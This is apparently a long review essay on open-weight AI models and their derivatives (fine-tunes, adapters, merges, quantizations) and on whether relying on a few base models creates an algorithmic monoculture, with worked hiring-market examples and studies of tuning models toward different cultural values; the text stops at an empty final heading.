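# Open-weight models and their derivatives: how much behaviour varies, and the risk of relying on a few base models

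## Base models, their derivatives and the question of diversity

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has the working model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise require only that the weights be widely available. They add that release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

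Many people who download an open-weight model change it and publish the result. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts nearly three million model repositories. Hundreds of thousands of these are derivatives, which are made by changing the weights of an existing model, and they come from a far smaller number of originals. Researchers disagree about how this affects the variety of AI behaviour. The derivatives might behave in many different ways, or they might share a handful of behaviours and repeat the same mistakes. The answer depends partly on how people modify a model and how much of the original is left afterwards.

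### How a derivative comes about

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network to predict text, typically the next word given the words before it. The answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it and the developer can use enormous amounts. IBM's documentation page *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* lists 12 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model with 8.1 billion parameters. After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a dependable assistant. IBM warns that this one "has not undergone any safety alignment" and may produce problematic outputs.

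Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests with good answers, then use preference training or reinforcement learning to reinforce the model's own answers that score well. IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* describes a later release, an instruction-following model that the company built from a pretrained one by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

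*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined ten models and seven reinforcement-learning and preference-training algorithms. It found that these algorithms changed only a small part of the network, in some cases as little as 5% of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning changed much more. With one of the algorithms, PRIME, about 70% of the parameters stayed the same throughout training. These percentages don't measure how much a model's behaviour changes, because altering a few important parameters can change its outputs substantially.

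After release, other people take over, and they have four main ways to modify the model.

Full fine-tuning continues training on the new owner's data and can change every weight. The original model stays recognisable in practice, though in principle nothing of it has to remain. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for verifying the ancestry of models from samples of their weights, cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 in which signs of lineage survived fine-tuning and even continued pretraining.

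Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a correction to them. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes the family of methods that build their updates around low-rank products. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model computes with

W′ = W + sBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. The saving is large. A square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, which is the width of the IBM model above, holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the pair holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. The trainer can publish those as a small separate file, an adapter, and anyone who removes it has the original back exactly. The alternative is to fold the adapter in. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) does this after each stage of training,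 adding the change to the base weights and saving the sum as a new model. The product BA is small to store but generally has no zeros in it, so folding it in alters nearly every number in the matrix a little. Among models that generate text or images, adapters are the usual method, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), while models that classify things almost always get full fine-tuning.

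Merging needs no training at all. Somebody takes two or more models and combines their weights, in the simplest case by averaging them. This works only within a family. *MERGE³* (2025), which presents a merging method for consumer hardware, treats it as a requirement that all the models be fine-tuned versions of the same base, and its experiments drew on 27 models that all descend from one, Mistral-7B. The arithmetic makes plain what happens to the base. If one parent is W + Δ₁ and the other is W + Δ₂, their average is

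W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2.

The merged model keeps the shared weights W in full and each parent's own changes at half strength. Because its parents all come from the same base model, a merge of this kind recombines variety that the family already had.

Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits each, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 8.1 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding slightly changes almost every weight, but the aim is for users to notice no difference. To help achieve this, Google trained the quantized versions of its Gemma 3 models for about 5,000 more steps, using the unquantized model's probabilities as the target, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

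Quantization mostly preserves a model's behaviour, but it can change individual answers even when overall accuracy barely moves, which matters for any study of diversity. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) tested many quantization schemes and found that accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original because roughly as many answers flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. For Llama2-70b at 4 bits, between 3% and 8% of answers flipped. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found the same pattern across a range of precisions. Agreement on individual answers deteriorated at around four and three bits before accuracy fell much, and at around two bits accuracy collapsed in every model. Earlier work reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) indicates that quantization disproportionately affects questions on which the full model already had low confidence. At moderate precision,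 the flips therefore look more like different answers to questions the model was already unsure about than like a new set of dispositions.

Distillation resembles these methods but does not require reusing another model's weights. A developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", and the student can start from random weights and have a different size and design. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives the example of Gemma 3, which Google pretrained using distillation. The annotation rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights; sharing the same architecture or code is not enough. This rule is sensible, but it excludes pure distillation from family trees, which therefore miss one way that a model could easily acquire another's habits.

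### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers use "base model" in two senses, often without noting the difference. Many mean a pretrained model that has not been trained to follow instructions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses the term this way when it sorts its 22 models into 19 instruction-tuned models and three base models.

Hugging Face uses "base model" differently, to mean whatever parent a derivative declares. *Model Cards*, the site's guide to documenting a model, tells uploaders to fill in a "base_model" field for fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges alike. Its example of a base model is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that is itself a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. In *Add base_model*, a thread that Hugging Face employee julien-c opened on the site, a participant explains that the field should hold only the most immediate parent, so anyone who wants the earlier ancestors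 has to trace them one step at a time. A merge discussed in the thread lists the same Llama model as its parent seven times, so the number of declared parents does not reliably show the number of ancestors. The field is also voluntary, and *modelDNA* points out that nobody verifies it and many uploaders leave it empty.

The difference changes which models count as siblings, meaning derivatives of the same base model. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and its later Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are siblings because both come from one pretrained model. But if third parties quantized each of them, the copies would declare different parents, and a study that grouped models by declared parent would put them in separate families. This isn't rare, because people often build on the instruction-tuned release rather than the pretrained one. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) mapped 143 models of the Qwen-2.5-7B family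 and found that the Instruct version had the most lineage connections.

It is clearer to use "pretrained model" for the product of pretraining and "base model" for the model a derivative was made from, even if that model was already trained to follow instructions.

### The Granite family

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the declared parents. For example, the tree for IBM's granite-3.1 has 147 models, including the original, over five generations. The original has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and one has far more offspring than the other.

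The root is probably Granite-3.1-8B-Base, for which IBM's page shows a nearly identical set of derivatives, with 4 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. IBM made this model itself by training Granite-3.0-8B-Base on roughly 500 billion more tokens, to extend the passages it could handle from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. One level down, IBM's instruction-tuned version also has many copies. The page for one of them, LM Studio's *granite 3.1 8b instruct*, shows 29 quantizations of the instruction-tuned model.

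The 18 children certainly don't have 18 different behaviours. Thirteen are meant to behave like their parent and presumably do, apart from a few percent of flipped answers, or worse at very low precision. The other five may differ, but a fine-tune can change a great deal or hardly anything, and the tree doesn't show which. Counting 146 derivative files is therefore not evidence of variety in behaviour.

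Laufer and colleagues compared the text of models' metadata, such as licences, languages and task labels. They report that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than either resembles the parent. This does not show that the models behave alike, because two models with the same labels can answer questions quite differently. To learn about behaviour, researchers have to run the models on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

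### Monoculture, and what is in dispute

The concern about sameness borrows the term "monoculture" from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, such as employers screening applicants. They proved that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock comparable to crop disease, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer.

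Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term "monoculture" to cover systems that are not identical but share components, such as training data or an underlying model. The wider definition is the useful one for derivatives because it includes two companies that fine-tune the same base model on their own data, however differently their products behave. The 2021 definition excludes them because they do not run the same algorithm. Calling the situation a monoculture therefore does not establish whether it is harmful. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider the strict case, in which one algorithm makes every decision in a domain, and argue that even this is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

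People often conflate three questions in this debate: whether releasing weights makes the behaviour of AI systems more diverse than it would otherwise be, how much derivatives differ from their base and from one another, and what risks come from relying on a few bases. An answer to one does not settle the others. Two fine-tunes might differ sharply in tone and subject matter and still get the same medical question wrong. Derivatives that agree on nearly everything could still be more varied than a market in which everyone uses one closed model.

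Kapoor and colleagues argue that because people can customise open models more easily, the systems they build may behave more diversely, which would soften the effects of monoculture. The opposing position is that derivatives inherit the faults of their base, so systems with a common origin fail together. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that any flaws in such a model "are blindly inherited by all adapted models". The 2022 paper turned this idea into a testable claim, the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if deployed systems share components, more people will experience failure from every one of them. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang co-wrote all three papers, so the two positions do not come from separate groups of researchers. The third position is that models grow alike whatever base they come from, in which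 case neither modifying the existing bases nor adding new ones would add much variety.

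## The argument that open weights make behaviour more diverse

In a position paper on the benefits and risks of open models, Kapoor and colleagues argue that these models may lead to more diverse behaviour in the applications built on them, because they are easier to customise. Their argument starts from the concern about monoculture, where many applications depend on one foundation model (a large general model that other developers build on). They compare the risk to that of Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that endangered a huge number of computers because so many ran on Intel or ARM-based processors.

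The argument that open weights make behaviour more diverse seems plausible. Customers of a closed model get the same refusals and style unless the provider lets them change something. With the weights, a hospital can train a model on patient records that it cannot send to another company. A developer can improve the model in a language it handles badly, and a researcher who wants to simulate abusive comments can use a model without a safety filter. Kapoor and colleagues mention uses like these, and they count the resulting fragmentation as a disadvantage because heavy customisation makes economies of scale harder to achieve.

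Their second argument is about who decides what a model may do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone for every user, much as social media platforms set the rules for what people can post. The developer of an open model makes the initial choices, but anyone who builds on the model can make different ones. Kapoor and colleagues think this matters because people increasingly get the information they rely on through foundation models.

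Either of these arguments can hold without the other. A thousand developers might be free to choose how their models behave and still choose much the same behaviour. A single closed provider could offer its customers a wide range of behaviours while keeping the final say over them all.

Recent arguments for open weights are often about control. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls for a strong open ecosystem that would encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. In a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a contributor writing on Ukraine's behalf says the country chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Both statements concern who decides how a model behaves. They give little support to the prediction that behaviour will vary more, since a government can own its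 model and still leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

### What the argument assumes

Kapoor and colleagues do not break the diversity argument into steps, but it needs five things to be true:

1. Many applications rest on one model.
2. Having the weights allows deeper changes than a closed provider's fine-tuning service.
3. Developers use that freedom.
4. Their changes alter behaviour that matters.
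5. The changes go in different directions.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly cite earlier work, including the monoculture papers of 2021 and 2022, for the claim that many applications rest on one model. They also give a good reason to expect this, which is the cost of training a new model. Meta needed 3.3 million hours of processor time to train its Llama 2 models, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. Most companies will adapt an existing model rather than pay that. The cost doesn't establish how few base models the derivatives actually rest on, which has to be measured separately.

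The claim about deeper changes has the best support. Someone with the weights can fine-tune them by any method, quantize them or prune them (remove parts of the network). In January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, but Kapoor and colleagues describe such services as more restrictive, more costly and limited to whatever the provider has implemented. The details will have dated, but providers still decide which changes to allow. The paper also cites evidence that customers can fine-tune away the safety training of closed models, so the difference between open and closed models is one of degree.

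The paper gives examples of developers using the freedom to modify open-weight models, such as medical chatbots and the many offshoots of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but no count. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, now provides a partial count for governments. It reports that 50 of the 139 projects are language models and that 40 of those disclose how their makers built them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. So more than half of the 40 modified an existing model, though the count doesn't show how much they changed.

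Modifying an open-weight model can clearly change its safety behaviour. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily got around its filters against sexual imagery, and pornography from modified versions spread quickly. It is much less clear that ordinary customisation changes behaviour to a similar degree. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found regional language models to be "fluent but foreign", because they had learned the local language but still reflected American values. Measurements are needed to establish how much fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour.

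The claim that the changes go in different directions is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest of the five. The safety example counts against it, because if a thousand people remove the refusals from the same model, all thousand models differ from the base in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which concerns machine learning in general, gives another reason for doubt. It cites work showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Diverse models are therefore possible, but standard training often fails to produce them unless someone deliberately intervenes.

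Kapoor and colleagues report no experiment on diversity, such as a comparison of derivatives' outputs with one another or with those of closed models, so they are right to qualify their claim with "may". They are similarly careful about the economic benefits of openness, which they call largely undocumented.

### More diverse than what?

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would still have to choose what to compare open models with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a general version of this point. Saying that models agree too much means that they agree more than independent models would, so the conclusion depends on what one assumes independent models would do. It also depends on which models and questions one includes. For example, it is no cause for concern if ten models all add up a column of figures correctly.

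An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ten companies each run an assistant, and a researcher asks all ten the same yes-or-no questions on matters where reasonable people differ. Each question has a usual answer, and each assistant departs from it on a share p of the questions, independently of the other assistants. Two assistants disagree when exactly one of them departs from the usual answer, which happens on a share 2p(1 − p) of the questions.

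| What the ten companies use | Departs from the usual answer (p) | Two assistants disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One closed model, each with its own instructions | 2% | about 4% |
| Ten derivatives of one open base | 10% | 18% |
| Ten separately trained models | 30% | 42% |

The open derivatives are far more diverse than ten customers of one closed model, but far less diverse than ten separately trained models. Supporters and critics of open weights could therefore both correctly cite this table.

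The results also depend on the assumptions. If all ten derivatives depart from the usual answer on the same 10% of questions, they never disagree with one another, and the customers of the closed model are the more varied group. If separately trained models depart on only 5% of questions, they disagree 9.5% of the time, and the open derivatives are more varied than both alternatives. People who believe that models converge whatever their origin expect something like this second case.

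The number of bases can matter more than whether they are open. Suppose the ten companies split evenly between two closed models, which differ as much as any two separately trained models do. Of the 45 pairs of companies, 25 now use different models. The average rate of disagreement rises from about 4% to about 25%, which is higher than the 18% for ten derivatives of a single open base. Disagreement among open derivatives would also rise if developers built them on several bases.

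The fairest comparison is with what developers would have done without the open model. A start-up that can't afford to train a model would probably have rented a closed one, so for start-ups open release most likely adds variety. Some governments might have trained their own, as the 17 national projects that started from scratch did, and open release could reduce variety where an open base replaces such a project. Judging the overall effect requires knowing how many developers are in each position, and neither side of the debate has supplied that number.

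### Tuning models to different human values

The argument about who decides depends on people with different values being able to get models that reflect those values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can get such models, and built a dataset, Community Alignment, to make it easier. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which develops the Llama models.

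The researchers first compared what people want with what models offer. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help talking to one's mother, and picked a favourite among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between.

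The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 open and commercial models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two scales.

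The 41% figure exaggerates how badly the default Llama answer serves people, because the main analysis left out every case in which a person chose that answer. People chose it from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, whereas random choice among four answers would give 25%. Even when those cases are included, a substantial share of people in every country preferred answers that leaned towards survival values.

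On these everyday requests, preferences differed a great deal within each country and very little between countries. Relying on national models, with one per country, would therefore miss most of the variety.

The lack of variety also makes a model harder to change. In preference training, people choose among candidate answers and the model learns from their choices. If all the candidates express the same values, people cannot show a preference for others. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values. When they instead asked for four answers at once "that represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

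To see whether this affected what a model could learn, they tried to tune two Llama models towards each end of both scales. The requests came from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and the GPT-4o judge chose the preferred answers. The table gives results for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the tuned model's win rate, or how often the judge found its answer closer to the target values than the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change.

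| Target values | Trained on independent answers from one model | Trained on independent answers from 21 models | Trained on deliberately diverse answers | Prompted with ten diverse examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% | 54% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% | 53% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% | 77% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% | 43% |

The column for deliberately diverse answers is good evidence that fine-tuning can move one base model's values in opposite directions. With suitable data, researchers could make the same Llama model more traditional or more secular. Drawing candidate answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety, which suggests that adding more models does not by itself produce a wide range of values.

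A win rate shows which way a model moved but not how far, and an answer can be more traditional than the original without being very traditional. The same judge also chose the training answers and scored the results, which is reasonable for comparing training data but makes the rates a poor guide to what human readers would notice.

The results also bear on whether varied behaviour requires access to the weights. Training moved the model much further than ten examples in a prompt did, which favours people who can train. But a one-sentence request was enough to make models produce a wider range of values, and that works on closed models too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have already learned about other values but don't express them by default. A closed provider could therefore offer a good deal of variety if it wanted to.

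The Community Alignment dataset applies the method at scale. It contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the same five countries, collected in two waves in 2025. Of these, 66% are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which lets researchers see how opinions on the same request differ. People explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The sample is less representative than the YouGov survey's because everyone needed some English and 69% of the Indian participants were men, but Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Although the dataset is meant to encourage pluralism, it depends on one open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for every candidate answer.

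The tuning experiments used PRISM's requests and an AI judge, so they did not test the choices that people made in the new dataset. Agarwal and colleagues tested those choices by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the dataset and measuring how close its answers came to a country's cultural profile, taken from an older survey of managers. The match improved moderately for India but did not improve for Brazil.

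Their own dataset, PLURAL, did better. They turned answers to a large international values survey into about 500,000 artificial preference examples, and used these to train a separate copy of the same Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The gap between model and country shrank by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a blind test, people from India, Brazil and Japan picked the tuned model's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time, though the researchers had selected the questions on which the two models differed most.

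The five tuned models nevertheless stayed close together. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. The data were not the main obstacle, since a simple classifier identified which of the five countries a person came from 78% of the time using their examples, against 20% by chance. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether models tuned from one base diverge, and the researchers were deliberately trying to make them differ. Tuning produced more diversity than giving all five countries the same untuned Llama, but the gain was small compared with how much the countries themselves differ.

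## The argument that a shared base makes systems fail alike

The argument against relying on a few base models began with a simpler case, in which everyone uses the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled it as a hiring market. Firms cannot see candidates' true values, so each uses a ranking that contains some errors. A firm can have its own staff produce the ranking, with errors independent of those at other firms, or it can use an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms then take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total true value of the people they hire.

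Kleinberg and Raghavan proved, for the case of two firms, that a more accurate algorithm can lower this total. Under fairly natural conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever its rival does. Yet if both adopt it, both end up worse off than if neither had. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

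The loss comes from the firm that picks second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same errors, whereas its own ranking would add new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee that has hired its favourite candidate and needs one more person. It can take the runner-up or meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh. In many standard models of ranking errors, meeting again gives the better hire on average.

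### An example with two firms and three candidates

Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. One of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking the probability

φ^(−d) / Z,

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy of whoever does the ranking, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.2 for the algorithm. With own judgement, Z is 1 + 2/2 + 2/4 + 1/8 = 2.625, so the correct ranking has a probability of 1/2.625, or 38.1%.

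| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

If the firm that picks first uses its own judgement, it hires A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7, for an average value of 3 × 4/7 + 2 × 2/7 + 1 × 1/7 = 2.429. If it uses the algorithm, the average is 3 × 0.602 + 2 × 0.274 + 1 × 0.124 = 2.478, which is 0.049 higher.

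For the firm that picks second, the comparison goes the other way. If both firms use the algorithm, it gets whoever is second on the shared list. A and C are equally likely to be there, so the average is exactly 2. If both use their own judgement, the result depends on who has gone:

- If A has gone (probability 4/7), the firm prefers B to C two times in three, for an average of 1.667.
- If B has gone (2/7), it prefers A to C 16 times in 21, for an average of 2.524.
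- If C has gone (1/7), it prefers A to B two times in three, for an average of 2.667.

Weighting these by their probabilities gives 2.054, which is 0.054 more than the algorithm's 2. The totals are therefore 4.483 (2.429 + 2.054) with own judgement and 4.478 (2.478 + 2) with the algorithm.

The firms adopt the algorithm anyway. Each is equally likely to pick first or second, so its expected hire is the average of the two positions:

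| | Rival uses own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses own judgement | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

In both columns the algorithm is the better choice. But when both firms choose it, they get 2.239 each, when they could have had 2.241.

The loss here is about a tenth of one percent. With these candidates, the paradox appears only if the algorithm's accuracy is in a narrow range, between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own judgement. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to raise the total, which reaches 4.538 at an accuracy of 2.5.

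### How large the loss can be

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also mostly small. In one with three candidates and a different kind of error, welfare falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without. Under Plackett–Luce, a well-known model of ranking, sharing has no effect. They also show that the damage can be severe in principle, since total welfare can go from positive to negative if a bad hire can cost a firm more than he or she produces.

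In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that if no hire has negative value and every firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a different person.)

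The reason is that each person a firm would hire under the best arrangement has either already been hired by another firm or is still available. If another firm has hired them, their value still counts towards the total. If they are still available, the firm could on average do at least as well by switching to the source it would use under the best arrangement, so a firm that doesn't switch must already be doing at least that well. One of these two cases accounts for at least half of the best possible total.

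Losses can come close to half of the total value, but the example that shows this is contrived. In it, only two of a huge number of candidates have any value, and they are worth nearly the same. Every firm uses the same algorithm, which always finds the better of the two and orders everyone else at random, so the second valuable candidate is almost always missed.

The guarantee also holds only if each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. A systematically biased source can violate this condition. If the right order is only half as likely as the wrong one for some pairs, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5, and with arbitrary bias the loss can grow with the number of firms. This matters for AI models because the worry about a shared base is largely about systematic bias.

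### From identical systems to shared components

Two companies that fine-tune the same model do not receive the same ranking, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theorem doesn't directly apply to them. In that model, the harm falls on firms, which hire weaker people on average. The component-sharing hypothesis of Bommasani and colleagues does cover companies that fine-tune the same model, and it concerns harm to individuals. It predicts that shared components will increase the number of people whom every system fails. Their measure of outcome homogenization divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would leave 0.1% of people with three failures. If the actual share is 5%, the ratio is 50. Dividing by the expected share keeps the measure from simply rewarding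 accurate systems, since even very accurate systems could all fail the same few people. A high ratio is not always a bad sign, because some applicants should be rejected everywhere, such as those who apply to law firms without having passed the bar exam.

One reason to expect shared components to have this effect is that human decision-makers vary. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one of those firms rejects unfairly has a reasonable chance elsewhere. If the firms all buy similar software, their decisions vary less. By 2021 more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor, HireVue, and between five and ten prominent vendors sold colleges software for managing enrolment.

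*Monoculture Robust Learning* also gives a statistical reason. A model can be wrong about a person because its training data lacked relevant examples, or because of chance during training, such as the random numbers it started from. Retraining on the same data can fix mistakes caused by chance but does little for gaps in the data. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in a thousand of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people contains none of them about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them all, however often developers repeat the training. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

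### When being rejected everywhere is a wrong

Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails that person, and others call this systemic exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan mention a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm applied for one job after another and was rejected every time. He eventually learned that all the employers used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

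In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. Arbitrariness alone, in their view, does not wrong anyone. If a manager rejects every application in a typeface she dislikes, the applicants can go elsewhere, and the next manager will probably have a different arbitrary rule. But they say broad exclusion can occur when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. Their argument therefore covers shared components as well as identical systems.

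Creel and Hellman's objection also differs from a complaint about discrimination, because it would apply even if the people excluded by a quirk of the software had nothing else in common. In later work, Creel argues that these people could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. She proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that the same applications do not fail everywhere.

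### Does monoculture exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the factual premise. They consider the most extreme case, in which software alone does the hiring and every firm uses the same ranking, because if this is fairly harmless then milder forms probably are too. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. Ten will end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the top-ranked applicant takes a job, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

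One reply is that a shared algorithm might exclude an entire social group. If members of the group lose out only when an algorithm ranks them in the bottom 10%, one biased algorithm seems much more likely than 90. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can also exclude people who rank low on none of them. Someone who comes second on all 90 lists gets nothing if each of the 90 firms has a different first choice. Whether sharing is worse for groups depends on the available algorithms. Sharing one guarantees that a group loses out if every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and that no group loses out entirely if none does. In the second case, separate algorithms might still exclude a group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no clear reason to think either case more realistic. For AI models, it seems at least as plausible that all the algorithms share a bias because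 their training data overlap, in which case using different algorithms would do little to protect the group.

They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. It would if it never changed its rankings, but any decent algorithm would take account of applicants' new experience and qualifications. They conclude that such exclusion gives no reason to prefer separate algorithms.

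The best reply to Hedden and Raghavan is that their main argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. When the number of good outcomes is not limited, a shared error means more failures in total. They accept this for film awards, since every ceremony could honour the same actor, though they expect ceremonies to have an incentive to differ. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, but many uses of language models resemble medicine more than hiring. If ten medical chatbots miss the same disease in a patient, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

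### Why applicants may prefer a shared algorithm

Even in hiring, different people can get the jobs when the number of rejections is the same. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which applicants also have preferences about where they work. Each firm scores applicants with some error and makes an offer to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the best offer they receive. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score for each applicant, while under what the paper calls polyculture, the errors in firms' scores are independent.

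Applicants do better on average under monoculture. A person whose single score is above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Under polyculture, a person may get only one offer, from a firm low on their list. Similarly, research on school admissions has found that more students get their first choice when all schools use the same lottery number for each student than when each school draws its own. Peng and Garg proved that monoculture helps applicants on average when preferences are random and errors are the same size under both systems. In simulations, applicants still ended up at firms higher on their lists under monoculture when many of them wanted the same firms.

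Firms do worse under monoculture, and by more than in the 2021 model. Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if their highest score is above the cutoff. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but a single score puts Bob ahead a quarter of the time. If each has many independent scores and very large errors are rare enough, Alice's best score will almost always exceed Bob's. As the number of firms grows, they end up hiring only the best candidates, even though they don't share information. Under monoculture, the errors in the single score remain however many firms there are. In a later paper, Peng and Garg found the opposite for polyculture when very large errors are common, with the market choosing almost at random.

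Some strong applicants are therefore more likely to get their first choice under monoculture and also more likely to get no job at all. Whether monoculture is better for them depends on how much they dislike risk. The model supports part of Creel and Hellman's argument, because sharing an algorithm increases the number of people who are without a job due to a scoring error rather than their ability, although it does not increase the total number without jobs. Peng and Garg say their results do not address whether monoculture spreads racial or socioeconomic bias.

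### Effort and gaming

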